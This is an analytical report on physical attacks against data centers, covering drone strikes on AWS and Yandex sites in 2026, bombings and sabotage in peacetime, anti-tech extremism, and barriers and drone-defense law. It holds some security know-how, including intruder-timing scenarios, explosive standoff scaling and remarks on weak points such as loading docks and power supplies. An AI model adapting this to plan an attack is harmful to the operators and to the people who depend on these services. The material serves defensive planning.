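Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. The zones are physically separate, each with its own power, cooling and network equipment, and are connected by fast links, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. A customer who runs a service in two zones can keep it running if one fails. AWS has three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

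The strikes came around March 1, 2026, just after a US and Israeli assault killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, each in a different zone. In Bahrain, a drone struck close to a third facility and damaged it.

AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Fire departments also shut off power and generators while they put out fires started by debris. The shutoff probably also took down servers that the drones and water had not damaged.

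The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services and the businesses that relied on them. In Bahrain, one zone had a long power outage and connection problems. AWS at first blamed the disruption on connectivity and power problems. By March 3 it had confirmed the direct hits and warned of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

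A second AWS zone in Bahrain went down in April, taking the whole region offline, according to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, attributes the outage to another Iranian drone strike.

On September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that some data was permanently lost. It could not restore data held only in one particular availability zone (AZ) in the UAE or only in the Bahrain region. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". These services use more than one zone so that they can survive the loss of a building. This works well against an accidental fire or a failed power line, which seldom affects two sites at once, but an attacker can deliberately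 hit several.

AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones in September, so all three had unrestored resources. Drones had struck only two of them in March. The zone they didn't strike may have depended on shared regional infrastructure, which AWS was also still repairing, or it may have been damaged later.

Other AWS regions took over much of the affected regions' work. AWS had urged customers in March to back up their data and move out. By September, most customers had restarted elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy, according to AWS statements quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE and promised an update on that region in the coming months and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

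### Data centers in Ukraine

Russian forces damaged or destroyed the data centers of at least eight companies in Ukraine between late September and October 8, 2026, according to the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (*Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*). Meduza describes systematic attacks on Ukrainian digital hubs, including facilities of Cosmonova and Datagroup.

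This count comes from journalists and is much less informative than AWS's statements. It does not separate damaged sites from destroyed ones, and a single company may have several buildings. It also does not include which services failed, how long they were down or where customers went. The Ukrainian case is therefore good evidence that a state will attack many data centers in a short time, but weak evidence of how well the data centers recover.

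### Three Yandex sites in four days

Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six large data centers between October 8 and 11, 2026. Yandex, a Russian technology company, runs search, email, taxi, delivery and payment services, and rents cloud computing to other companies.

The first was in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the grounds of a machine-tool plant. Yandex confirmed that a drone attack had started a fire there and affected part of the infrastructure, and the whole site stopped working. NASA's satellite fire map showed a blaze there shortly after 2 a.m., according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Some Russian media left out the cause. The news agency Interfax ran the company's statement almost word for word, but replaced the fire and the drones with "an incident occurred."

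The next day, drones hit the site in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow, and completely disabled several of its modules (sections). Yandex had called Kaluga its most powerful data center in Russia. It was designed for more than 3,800 racks and 63 megawatts, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI site can supply about 16 times as much power to its computers. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that a strike on October 11 took a third data center, near Vladimir, east of Moscow, completely offline.

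Yandex had also blurred Sasovo, Kaluga and two other cloud sites on its own online maps, though it is not clear when. Blurring Sasovo and Kaluga on one map offered little protection against a state, because by then the Sasovo site had been open for years and Yandex had published its plans for Kaluga.

Yandex's customers lost email, file storage, payments, taxis and food delivery. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also lists failures at companies that use Yandex's infrastructure or whose websites went down at the same time, including news sites, a restaurant chain, St. Petersburg's Pulkovo airport and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Some Yandex Pay users could not access their money. Yandex said the funds were safe but could not say when all its services would work again. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could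 not order taxis or food.

To prepare for losing a data center, Yandex regularly held drills in which it shut down one of its six and moved the load to the other five, according to a BBC report cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*.

These drills were not enough because the spare capacity a company needs rises quickly with the number of sites it loses. Suppose six equal sites share the load evenly. If one fails, each of the others has to do 20 percent more work. If two fail, the increase is 50 percent, and if three fail, the work doubles. The company can therefore run its sites at up to 83 percent of capacity if it prepares to lose one, but at only 50 percent if it prepares to lose three. These figures only approximate Yandex's case, since its sites differ in size and it lost two and part of a third, but few companies would pay for that much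 spare equipment.

Yandex ran out of spare capacity within days. After the Sasovo strike, it advised cloud customers to move their work to its other zones, but customers who moved to Kaluga risked a second outage the next day. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud switched to emergency mode and advised customers to arrange backup capacity with three competitors. Yandex also changed its user agreement to treat drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control, for which it accepts no liability.

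Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Experts had estimated that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months, so Yandex probably restored its services mainly by rearranging its remaining machines. On October 29 it also withdrew its 2026 financial forecast, citing "additional external factors," according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026).

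In November, Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in its cloud and could not restore the other 2.84 percent. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and to customers having no backups on its platform. It said customers who used its cloud backup tools lost no data.

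How Yandex stores data helps explain this split. According to Meduza, when customers upload files to Yandex's cloud storage, the company automatically copies them to several data centers. But customers have to back up their own virtual machines, the simulated computers they rent to run their software, and Yandex's backup service costs extra. A customer who skipped it could have had their only copy in a building that burned.

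By December 2, nearly eight weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Yandex Disk, its file storage service for the public, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

### The supercomputers that train Yandex's models

The strikes also threatened the three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, on which Yandex trains models such as YandexGPT. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and according to Meduza, all three were in data centers that Ukraine hit. The supercomputers run on NVIDIA's A100 chips, three generations older than those in a Vera Rubin rack.

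At first, Yandex declined to say whether its three supercomputers had survived. On October 16, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicted that the strikes would probably set back Russian AI, because Russia could not easily replace the American-designed chips. Ten days later, Yandex announced that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations. The machines would resume training language models once back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

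That account comes from Yandex, which was due to report its quarterly results three days later and had good reason to sound reassuring. If the account is accurate, the fire stopped a whole data center but left its most valuable machines intact. Even so, the two in Sasovo were out of use for at least 18 days. A delay that long could hurt a developer in a close race, even if it lost no chips.

Moving the machines would be much harder at a large AI campus. A one-gigawatt site would have about 5,600 racks, and its operator would first have to find another site with enough power and liquid cooling for them. The AI industry is already short of such sites.

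### Sberbank's unfinished site

In the week of October 12, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A strike on an unfinished site mainly delays future capacity, because the site has few if any customers to cut off and probably little data to lose. The delay depends heavily on what the builders have already installed, and a strike on an empty shell destroys much less value than one a few months later, when the racks are in place.

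### What the attackers said

Haranas reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility for the AWS strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The claim shows what Iran wanted people to believe about its targets, but it is not evidence that the damaged buildings did military work. The data center may not have been the target in Bahrain in March, when the drone struck near the AWS facility, since Iran was also attacking airports, hotels, and oil and gas facilities in the region.

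Russia's Defense Ministry called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a "forced digital detox." The wording suggests that cutting people off from digital services was a goal of the strikes and not a side effect.

Kyiv called the Yandex strikes a response to those attacks. After the second strike, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said "we always respond in mirror-like fashion" but did not claim the strikes, according to *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026). Benson describes them as part of a wider Ukrainian campaign to weaken Russia's economy by hitting infrastructure that its largest businesses depend on. Ukraine may have had both motives, and either would be a reason to choose the data centers whose loss the most people would notice. Those are not necessarily the data centers that matter most for AI.

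Zelensky also said that social media had become less hateful because the strikes had reduced the number of Russian bots. Some cybersecurity experts reported that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49 percent of its usual level, but others soon disputed Zelensky's claim. A drop in traffic during a nationwide outage would not show that Yandex had been hosting the bots on purpose, or that the traffic would stay low once service returned.

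Iran has threatened to attack more data centers. In October its security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles. The UAE is reportedly reviewing that plan. A square campus of that size would have its center about 2.5 kilometers from the edge, but a drone could still reach it. The threat to Stargate UAE deserves some weight because Iran has already hit two data centers in the same country.

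### Direct hits, near misses and backups

The AWS and Yandex cases are detailed enough to compare.

| Operator | How drones hit it | State of services | Data lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in the UAE | Direct hits in two of three zones | Restoration unfinished after six months | Data held only in one zone |
| AWS in Bahrain | Near miss in March; second zone disrupted in April | Region offline; next update due in early 2027 | Data held only in the region |
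| Yandex | Strikes on three of six sites, two of which stopped completely | Key functions back after three weeks | 2.84 percent of cloud customers' data |

AWS lost a whole region's data in Bahrain, where a drone struck near a data center in March, but only one zone's data in the UAE, where the hits were direct. This does not show that near misses are worse, because Bahrain had a second disruption in April and AWS has not blamed the loss on any one strike. The March strike does show that a drone can miss a data center and still put a zone out of action. Engineers would need the distance and the size of the charge to test the cube-root law against that strike, but AWS said only that it was "in close proximity."

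Yandex and Amazon reported recovery differently, which partly explains why Yandex's looks much faster. Yandex counted a service as restored when its main functions worked again, wherever the computers were. Amazon reported on equipment and data in particular places, though many of its customers had been running normally in other regions for months. Yandex also had more reason to hurry, since its main market is Russia and millions of people use its taxis and payments every day. Amazon could move its customers to data centers abroad and wait for the war to end before rebuilding.

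Backups made the biggest difference to who lost data. A copy in another building was enough for many Yandex customers because three of the company's data centers escaped damage. In Bahrain, a copy in a second zone of the same region did not save customers' data. They needed one in another region, beyond the reach of the same attacks. Distance alone is not enough, though, because drones hit Sasovo and Kaluga, which are more than 350 kilometers apart, on consecutive days.

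An AI company can protect its model weights from this kind of loss fairly easily. They run to terabytes, far less than the roughly 100,000 terabytes that Yandex's customers lost, so keeping a copy on another continent costs little, though the company then has one more copy to guard.

Computing capacity is much harder to duplicate. Russia cannot easily buy A100s, so Yandex was lucky if all of its supercomputers did survive. Amazon can order new equipment and plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, but it has to compete for scarce parts. Justin Copie, who runs the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce capacity for running AI models already is.

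### Frontier training and failed attacks

None of these cases shows what would happen if drones hit a data center while it was training one of the most capable AI models of its time. Yandex trains language models at its sites, but the Council on Foreign Relations reported a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. The council expected the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. AWS described damage to cloud services and customers' data, but its statements do not establish whether anyone was training a large model in the damaged buildings.

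A cloud service can often keep running with fewer machines, while damage to one hall might stop a whole training run. But the public would hardly notice an outage at a training site. Yandex's customers knew within hours that something was wrong because their taxis and payments stopped working. A training site has no such customers, so its owner could keep quiet about an attack for longer.

Failed attacks are also missing from the record, because a drone shot down 20 kilometers from a data center is usually counted only in a daily total. On October 29, for example, Vedomosti reported in a headline that 170 drones had been destroyed over the Kaluga region in an evening and a night. Such totals do not show how many of the drones, if any, were heading for the Yandex site.

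Without those numbers, nobody can work out from public reports what share of attacks on data centers succeed. The known cases probably make the buildings look more vulnerable than they are, because almost all of the attacks were successful. They also happened within range of a state that was already launching large numbers of drones, so they are weak evidence of how likely an attack is in a country at peace.

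## Sabotage and bomb plots in peacetime

Court records and official inquiries describe only a few attacks on or near data centers in countries at peace. A vehicle bomb exploded outside a network building in Nashville, the FBI stopped a plot against an Amazon site in Virginia, and demonstrators in Nepal burned a data center. Other saboteurs have attacked the electricity supply that data centers share with the cities around them.

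### The Nashville bombing

Early on December 25, 2020, a man parked a recreational vehicle in front of an AT&T building in downtown Nashville, Tennessee. A recording told people to leave, and police were clearing the area when the vehicle exploded at about 6:30 a.m. The blast killed the bomber and injured several people. City officials had 41 affected buildings to assess, according to Insurance Journal's *Officials Assess Building Damage in Nashville from Christmas Bombing* (2021).

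The AT&T building was a telecommunications hub, not an AI data center, but its bombing is the closest known case to an attack on a city data center with no standoff. The building was full of network equipment, and anyone could park outside.

The building withstood the explosion and its equipment kept running on batteries, according to the FirstNet Authority, the federal agency that oversees FirstNet, the wireless network AT&T runs for emergency services. But the building had lost grid power, and fire and water had disabled the backup generators. The batteries ran out about six hours after the blast, and service failed across the region.

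An AI data center would probably not have had those six hours. Its batteries normally cover only the short gap before generators start, and running one gigawatt of computers for six hours would take six gigawatt-hours of storage.

The Nashville bombing cut off phone, internet or video service for AT&T customers across large parts of Tennessee, Kentucky and Alabama, according to *Nashville bombing spotlights vulnerable voice, data networks*, an Associated Press story published by WHYY. T-Mobile had problems as far away as Atlanta, 250 miles from the blast, because it carried some of its data over AT&T equipment. Nashville's airport halted flights for about three hours. Some hospitals lost their phones, internet or electronic records.

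The outage disrupted about 170 emergency call centers, according to *Communications Dependencies Case Study* (2022) by CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency. AT&T sent alerts about the failure, but some centers never received them because the explosion had also damaged the links that carried them. In Smyrna, Tennessee, the phone lines worked again by that evening, but callers had to give their names and locations because dispatchers could not see this information.

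AT&T had rerouted a good deal of traffic by 5 p.m. on the day of the bombing. It had restored 96 percent of its wireless network two days after the blast and nearly all services after three. The last emergency call centers returned to normal on January 1, a week after the explosion.

Sources differ on how long FirstNet was down. CISA says the outage lasted less than five hours, while the FirstNet Authority says nearly all users had service again within 48 hours. The shorter figure may apply to the area near the blast, where the first mobile cell site was working within four hours of the batteries running out.

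The criminal investigation caused part of the delay. AT&T had staff and equipment ready to restore backup power, but investigators kept them out of the building. Later a fire reignited and forced an evacuation, and workers found more damage near the power connections. Recovery still took only days, while Amazon's recovery in the Gulf was unfinished after six months. The main reason for the difference is probably that the equipment in Nashville survived.

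After the bombing, AT&T planned to review the power shutoffs in all its central offices and study how to improve its generators, according to Route Fifty's *Communications board digs into Christmas bombing outage* (2021). The company also asked officials for national rules that would let repair crews into crime scenes sooner. CISA recommends that owners consider spreading generators around a property and protecting them from floods. These measures would shorten an outage without adding standoff distance, so they suit downtown buildings whose owners cannot buy more land.

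The bomber may not have been targeting AT&T. An FBI spokesperson said nothing suggested the company had influenced his choice of location, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The FBI (2021) concluded that he acted alone, meant to kill himself, and chose a place and time that would have an impact while limiting injuries. It found no link to terrorism and no grievance against anyone in the area, though it acknowledged that only he knew his real reason.

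If the FBI is right, the region lost service because of where the building stood. A city data center is also exposed to attacks on its neighbors and on the street, so an owner who considers only attacks by people who object to data centers will underestimate the risk.

### The 2021 plot against Amazon in Virginia

In January 2021, a Texas man named Seth Aaron Pendley told an informant that he planned to blow up an Amazon data center. The informant introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives supplier. On April 8, agents arrested Pendley after he collected inert devices that he thought were bombs. He pleaded guilty in June to maliciously attempting to destroy a building with an explosive, and a federal judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*.

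Pendley hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet." He could not have disabled anything near that much, since all of Northern Virginia's data centers combined hold only a small share of the world's capacity. But a data center may still attract an attack that makes no strategic sense, because a plotter may be wrong about what it would achieve.

He believed the servers supported the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies, and he wanted to provoke a reaction that would turn Americans against what he saw as a dictatorship. Iran gave a similar reason for striking Amazon's sites. A company that serves governments can become a target for those governments' enemies, even if it also serves everyone else.

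The case is better evidence of intent than of ability. The FBI supplied the devices, and Pendley might never have obtained working ones without help. He was arrested in Texas, so the plot never tested the site's fences or guards.

### Attacks on the power supply

Standoff distance around a data center does not protect the power lines and substations outside its fence. In April 2013, gunfire damaged the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, which helps supply Silicon Valley. Grid operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, though repairs took almost a month. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off about 45,000 homes and businesses, some for several days. The local grid did not have enough spare routes to keep their power on. Neither attack had a known connection to data centers.

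On January 3, 2026, arsonists burned power cables in southwest Berlin, and their statement mentioned data centers. About 45,000 households and more than 2,200 businesses lost electricity, including 74 care homes, according to Frymark's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*. The German broadcaster DW (2026) also reported unheated apartments, disrupted rail lines and widespread internet outages. A temporary repair restored power on January 7, ending the city's longest outage since 1945.

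A far-left network called Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed responsibility for the attack, and the authorities judged the claim authentic. The group cited data centers in its statement, according to DCD's *Activists responsible for Berlin power cuts cite data centers in pamphlet* (2026), and called the attack an act of self-defense and international solidarity.

Frymark's publisher, the Warsaw research institute OSW (2026), links the group to two earlier attacks that affected technology companies. An arson attack in March 2024 cut power to Tesla's factory near Berlin. Another in September 2025 hit the Treptow-Köpenick district and the Adlershof technology park. Federal prosecutors confirmed on January 6 that they had opened a terrorism investigation into the latest attack, according to Computer Weekly. Three days later, the police still had no suspects in custody for any of the attacks,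 which OSW attributes partly to the fact that the group operates in small, independent cells.

The January attack was a poor way to hurt data centers, if that was the aim. Most data centers have generators and most apartments don't, so residents suffered first and probably most.

In the early hours of June 21, 2026, a homemade bomb exploded at a fenced substation in Mesa, Arizona, near Phoenix. The substation powers a nearby data center, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026). Police found a 23-year-old man there with severe burns after he called for help. In November, prosecutors announced that a grand jury had indicted him on one count each of arson, burglary and criminal damage, and on two weapons counts, as Corrado (2026) also reported in *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*.

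He has pleaded not guilty, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted on Arson and Weapons Charges in SRP Substation Bombing* (2026), and his trial is tentatively set for March 10, 2027. Prosecutors have not announced a motive. The data center may have been the reason for the alleged attack or just one of the substation's customers, so it is too early to count the case as anti-AI violence.

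The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, citing an April 2026 analysis in the journal *CTC Sentinel*, argues that better protection at data centers could push attackers toward sites like this one. This is plausible, but the Berlin and Mesa cases do not establish it, since nobody has shown that the attackers considered a data center first and found it too well defended.

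### Protest, threats and violence

A crowd can also damage a data center without a bomb. During protests in Nepal in 2025, demonstrators set fire to the Satungal data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, according to The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group. The group links the unrest to inequality, corruption and unemployment, and notes that the site was not an AI data center. As in Nashville, many people lost service because much of the network depended on one building.

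In 2026, US authorities began to watch for violence directed at AI. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*, published in May, describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, the offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. A New York report predicted that within five years AI could bring large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity." A fusion center in western Pennsylvania warned that foreign states, criminals and extremists might target data centers. Neither passage describes an attack that has taken place.

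The reports followed an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which had drawn unusual attention to anti-technology extremism, according to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology. On April 3, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber," according to ICCT, a counterterrorism institute in The Hague. Neither case involved damage to a data center.

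Attacks on technology are much older than AI. *Beyond Misuse*, the *CTC Sentinel* analysis from April, compares today's grievances with those of the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811, and the Earth Liberation Front, which carried out arsons in the 1990s and 2000s. It predicts that AI will create grievances over jobs, state power and personal life, and that some future violence will come from people counterterrorism agencies do not currently monitor.

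Online threats are common but hard to interpret. The Soufan Center (2026) found that sabotage of planned or operating data centers was the most frequent threat in the anti-AI posts it examined. Few people who write such posts will ever attempt sabotage. The Counter Extremism Project suggests that analysts look for a specific target, scouting of the site, the ability to attack and steps toward an attack. Pendley would have met most of these criteria, while someone who only wants a data center canceled would meet at most the first, by naming the site.

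Critics say the government reports blur that difference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of anti-tech extremists*, the New York report seems to put various ideologies, ordinary concerns and even trolling into one category. The Intercept obtained a similar report from a Philadelphia fusion center. The lawyer Paul Hetznecker told the outlet that this report treated constitutionally protected activity as a breeding ground for something sinister. WIRED ties the new category to White House directives against people with views such as "anti-capitalism," which is another reason to doubt that the reports measure only the danger of violence.

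Most opposition to data centers is lawful. Residents speak at hearings, sue, vote and ask for moratoriums. Two researchers on extremism, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Mauro Lubrano, told The National (2026) that people should not equate organized opposition or calls for regulation with anti-technology extremism. Lubrano thinks listening to opponents' concerns could reduce extremism. Investigators who watch every opponent also have less time for the few who are preparing an attack.

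Tensions were still rising in September 2026, when *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described arrests of residents at public meetings and threats to local officials. Threatening an official can be a serious crime, but an arrest at a meeting may result from a mere disruption. Counting either as sabotage would exaggerate the physical danger to data centers, because neither is an attack on one.

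### How often attacks happen

The risk consultancy RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025) reports only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure as of September 2025. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counts 39 attacks and 35 foiled plots against all kinds of targets in the United States that year. The total of 74, up from 58 in 2024, covers violence linked to extremist movements, online radicalization or personal grievances. Even after this increase, known attacks of this kind are few for a country with more than 3,000 data centers and many other possible targets.

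Foiled plots are easier to find in peacetime than in war because prosecutors publicize them. Small attacks are easier to miss because most anti-technology attacks draw little attention, according to GNET, and because an owner may prefer to describe a fire or a cut cable as an ordinary fault.

Even a complete record of attacks would be compatible with a wide range of rates. Suppose that nobody has set off a vehicle bomb at a US data center since the start of 2020, almost seven years ago. If such bombings came at random, at a steady average of r per year, the chance of seeing none in seven years would be e^(−7r). That chance falls to 5 percent when r reaches about 0.43, or one bombing every two years and four months. Seven years without a bombing are therefore compatible with rates from near zero to about four a decade. At the upper rate, an average site among 3,000 would have about a 1 in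 7,000 chance of being bombed each year.

Counting Nashville as a data center bombing would by itself raise the upper figure by more than half, to about 0.68 a year. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful while public anger about AI is growing. A famous AI campus may also face a much higher risk than the average site.

This uncertainty affects decisions about protection. In FEMA's sample assessment, lowering the threat score for a vehicle bomb from 3 to 2 would move the data center from high risk to medium. There are too few known attacks for an owner to judge which score is right.

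## Barriers, drone defenses and dispersal

Owners can assess how well a site would withstand an attack even if they cannot tell how likely one is. Barriers and guards can stop people and vehicles on the ground. Private owners in the United States can lawfully do little more about drones than watch for them, so backups and spare computing capacity elsewhere matter more against that threat.

### The race between intruders and guards

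Layered protection puts several barriers between the street and the equipment, such as a fence, the building's outer doors and the door of the data hall. After the first alarm, the remaining barriers only have to delay the intruder for longer than the guards need to check the alarm and arrive.

In a hypothetical attack, an intruder needs one minute to get over the fence, two to cross the grounds, four to break through an outer door and five to break into the data hall. Guards need one minute to check an alarm on camera and seven to arrive. If a fence sensor sounds as the intruder starts to climb, the guards arrive four minutes before the intruder gets into the data hall. If the first alarm sounds when the intruder starts on the outer door, they arrive one minute before. If it sounds when the intruder starts on the data hall door, they arrive three minutes too late. A stronger fence would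 not help in that last case, because a barrier only gives guards more time if the intruder is detected before getting through it.

A downtown building with no fence or grounds loses the first three minutes of warning because its earliest alarm is at the outer door. Guards stationed inside the building can make up for this. If they arrive in three minutes instead of seven, the margin grows from one minute to five, which is longer than the fenced site's margin.

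NPSA advises owners to deter, detect and delay attackers so that guards can arrive before the attackers get through the barriers, but its data center guidance gives no delay times. An owner has to measure those by testing the site's own fence and doors, and has to time the guards' response in drills.

### What can replace distance on a city site

The driver of a vehicle bomb does not need to get into the building, so a barrier has to stop the vehicle, and one that only delays it may not be enough. Under ASTM F2656, a US standard for crash-testing barriers, testers drive a vehicle of known weight into a barrier at a known speed and record how far it gets. A truck at 50 miles an hour carries nearly three times the energy of the same truck at 30, so a lighter barrier can be sufficient if bends slow traffic on the way in.

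A barrier at the curb preserves a building's existing standoff but doesn't increase it. If a building stands 3 meters from the curb and the city lets the owner close a 2.5-meter-wide parking lane, putting the barrier on the far side of the lane increases the standoff to 5.5 meters. By the cube-root law, producing the same peak pressure at the wall would then take about six times as much explosive. Closing the whole street would increase the standoff further.

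Fences, sensors and guarded entrances cannot make up for a building being too close to a bomb on a public street. An ordinary fence may not stop a truck, and a sensor only gives warning. A guarded entrance does keep vehicles out of a loading dock or underground garage, where a bomb would be among the worst cases because there is no standoff at all. Some owners avoid that risk by having deliveries checked at another site first.

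A city site can be protected against intruders on foot nearly as well as a rural one, because most of the security layers can be indoors. NPSA recommends grilles on ducts large enough for a person to climb through, mesh on smaller ducts that an insider could use to pass material out, and locked, monitored covers on the chambers where cables enter. It also advises owners to keep sensitive design details out of public planning documents, which could be hard where residents are demanding to know more about a proposed data center.

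### Watching for drones

Detecting a drone and stopping it require different equipment and fall under different laws. Cameras, infrared sensors, microphones and radar can detect drones. A receiver can also pick up Remote ID, a signal that US rules require most drones to broadcast. *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, points out that people planning an attack are the least likely to broadcast it.

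A warning gives staff little time, because a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers 2 kilometers in 72 seconds. That may be long enough to move people away from the outer walls, but police who are not already at the site will arrive too late to stop the drone.

### Who may stop a drone in the United States

Federal law prohibits destroying or seizing an aircraft, which can include a drone. Jamming a drone's signals or hacking its controls may break other laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Congress exempted some federal agencies from these laws in 2018. In December 2025, the SAFER SKIES Act extended similar powers to state and local police and prison officers, and an interim rule setting the conditions took effect on July 1, 2026.

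| Who | Watching for drones | Stopping a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, private guards and contractors | Lawful with cameras, infrared, microphones and radar; unclear for some radio receivers | Generally unlawful |
| State and local police | Lawful; methods that intercept signals require online training | Lawful for certified officers who face a credible threat |
| Justice and Homeland Security departments | Lawful | Lawful under conditions set by Congress |

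Federal regulations allow a police force's contractors to maintain counter-drone equipment, but not to operate it against a drone or decide that a drone is a threat. A data center does not need a special federal designation to get police protection. A senior official of the police force decides whether the site belongs to a protected category, such as critical infrastructure.

Police must give notice at least 30 days before an operation that could stop drones and file a plan at least seven days before, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that a critical infrastructure site can have a standing plan for up to 365 days, so local police could legally protect it year-round if they have the staff.

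The FBI runs the only center that certifies officers to stop drones, and by July 1 it had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. That is about one officer for every 50 US data centers, and those officers also have to protect stadiums, airports and prisons. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026), an FBI official expects to train about 150 people a year and says a police program that can stop drones often costs around $500,000.

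Even a trained officer may have to let a drone go, because the rule forbids any action that would endanger the public more than the drone does. The officer has to consider falling debris and disrupted communications. Both are bigger risks over a downtown street than over a rural campus, so police may have fewer options at the sites with the least standoff.

The law on radio detection is less clear. The rule lists cameras, infrared, acoustic sensors and radar as examples of methods that need no special authority, but it does not mention radio receivers. The FBI official said in July that private sites could keep using receivers that do not intercept communications. Crenshaw and Roberti want the final rule to confirm this because they fear owners will otherwise give up a useful way to track drones.

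### Proposals to give owners more power

In May 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) proposed letting critical infrastructure sites apply for a restriction on drone flights overhead. Private owners currently need a government sponsor to get one, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The 16 eligible sectors include information technology and communications, but each site would also have to meet criteria for its sector and prove a need. The FAA estimates the total cost at $21 million to $31 million a year if more than 9,000 sites take part, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site.

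A flight restriction is cheap because it is only a legal boundary. It would not physically block a drone or allow the data center's owner to stop one. It would mainly keep law-abiding pilots away, so that guards and police can concentrate on the remaining drones. There may still be many of them. By June 20, 2026, nine days after the soccer World Cup began, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace at US venues.

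The U.S. Senate's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in April, would go further by allowing some private owners and their trained guards to disable or destroy threatening drones. It would cover sites that the Department of Homeland Security designates as high-risk, including at least nuclear plants, key substations and power grid control centers, according to CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*. Data centers are not on that minimum list, so the bill would cover them only if the department designated them as high-risk.

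### Nets, interceptors and a Russian decree

Russia has put more of the responsibility for protecting infrastructure on owners. A decree that President Vladimir Putin signed in late August 2026 lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it adequately, including from drones. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the new rules also affect data centers, especially those that serve government agencies, banks and major service providers. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the Russian hosting company RUVDS, said some data centers had already begun strengthening the defenses around their outdoor equipment. He expects construction and equipment costs to rise significantly and customers to eventually pay for the increase.

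Ukrainian drones hit the three Yandex sites about six weeks after the decree. Few operators could have finished much protective work by then, so the strikes are a poor test of it.

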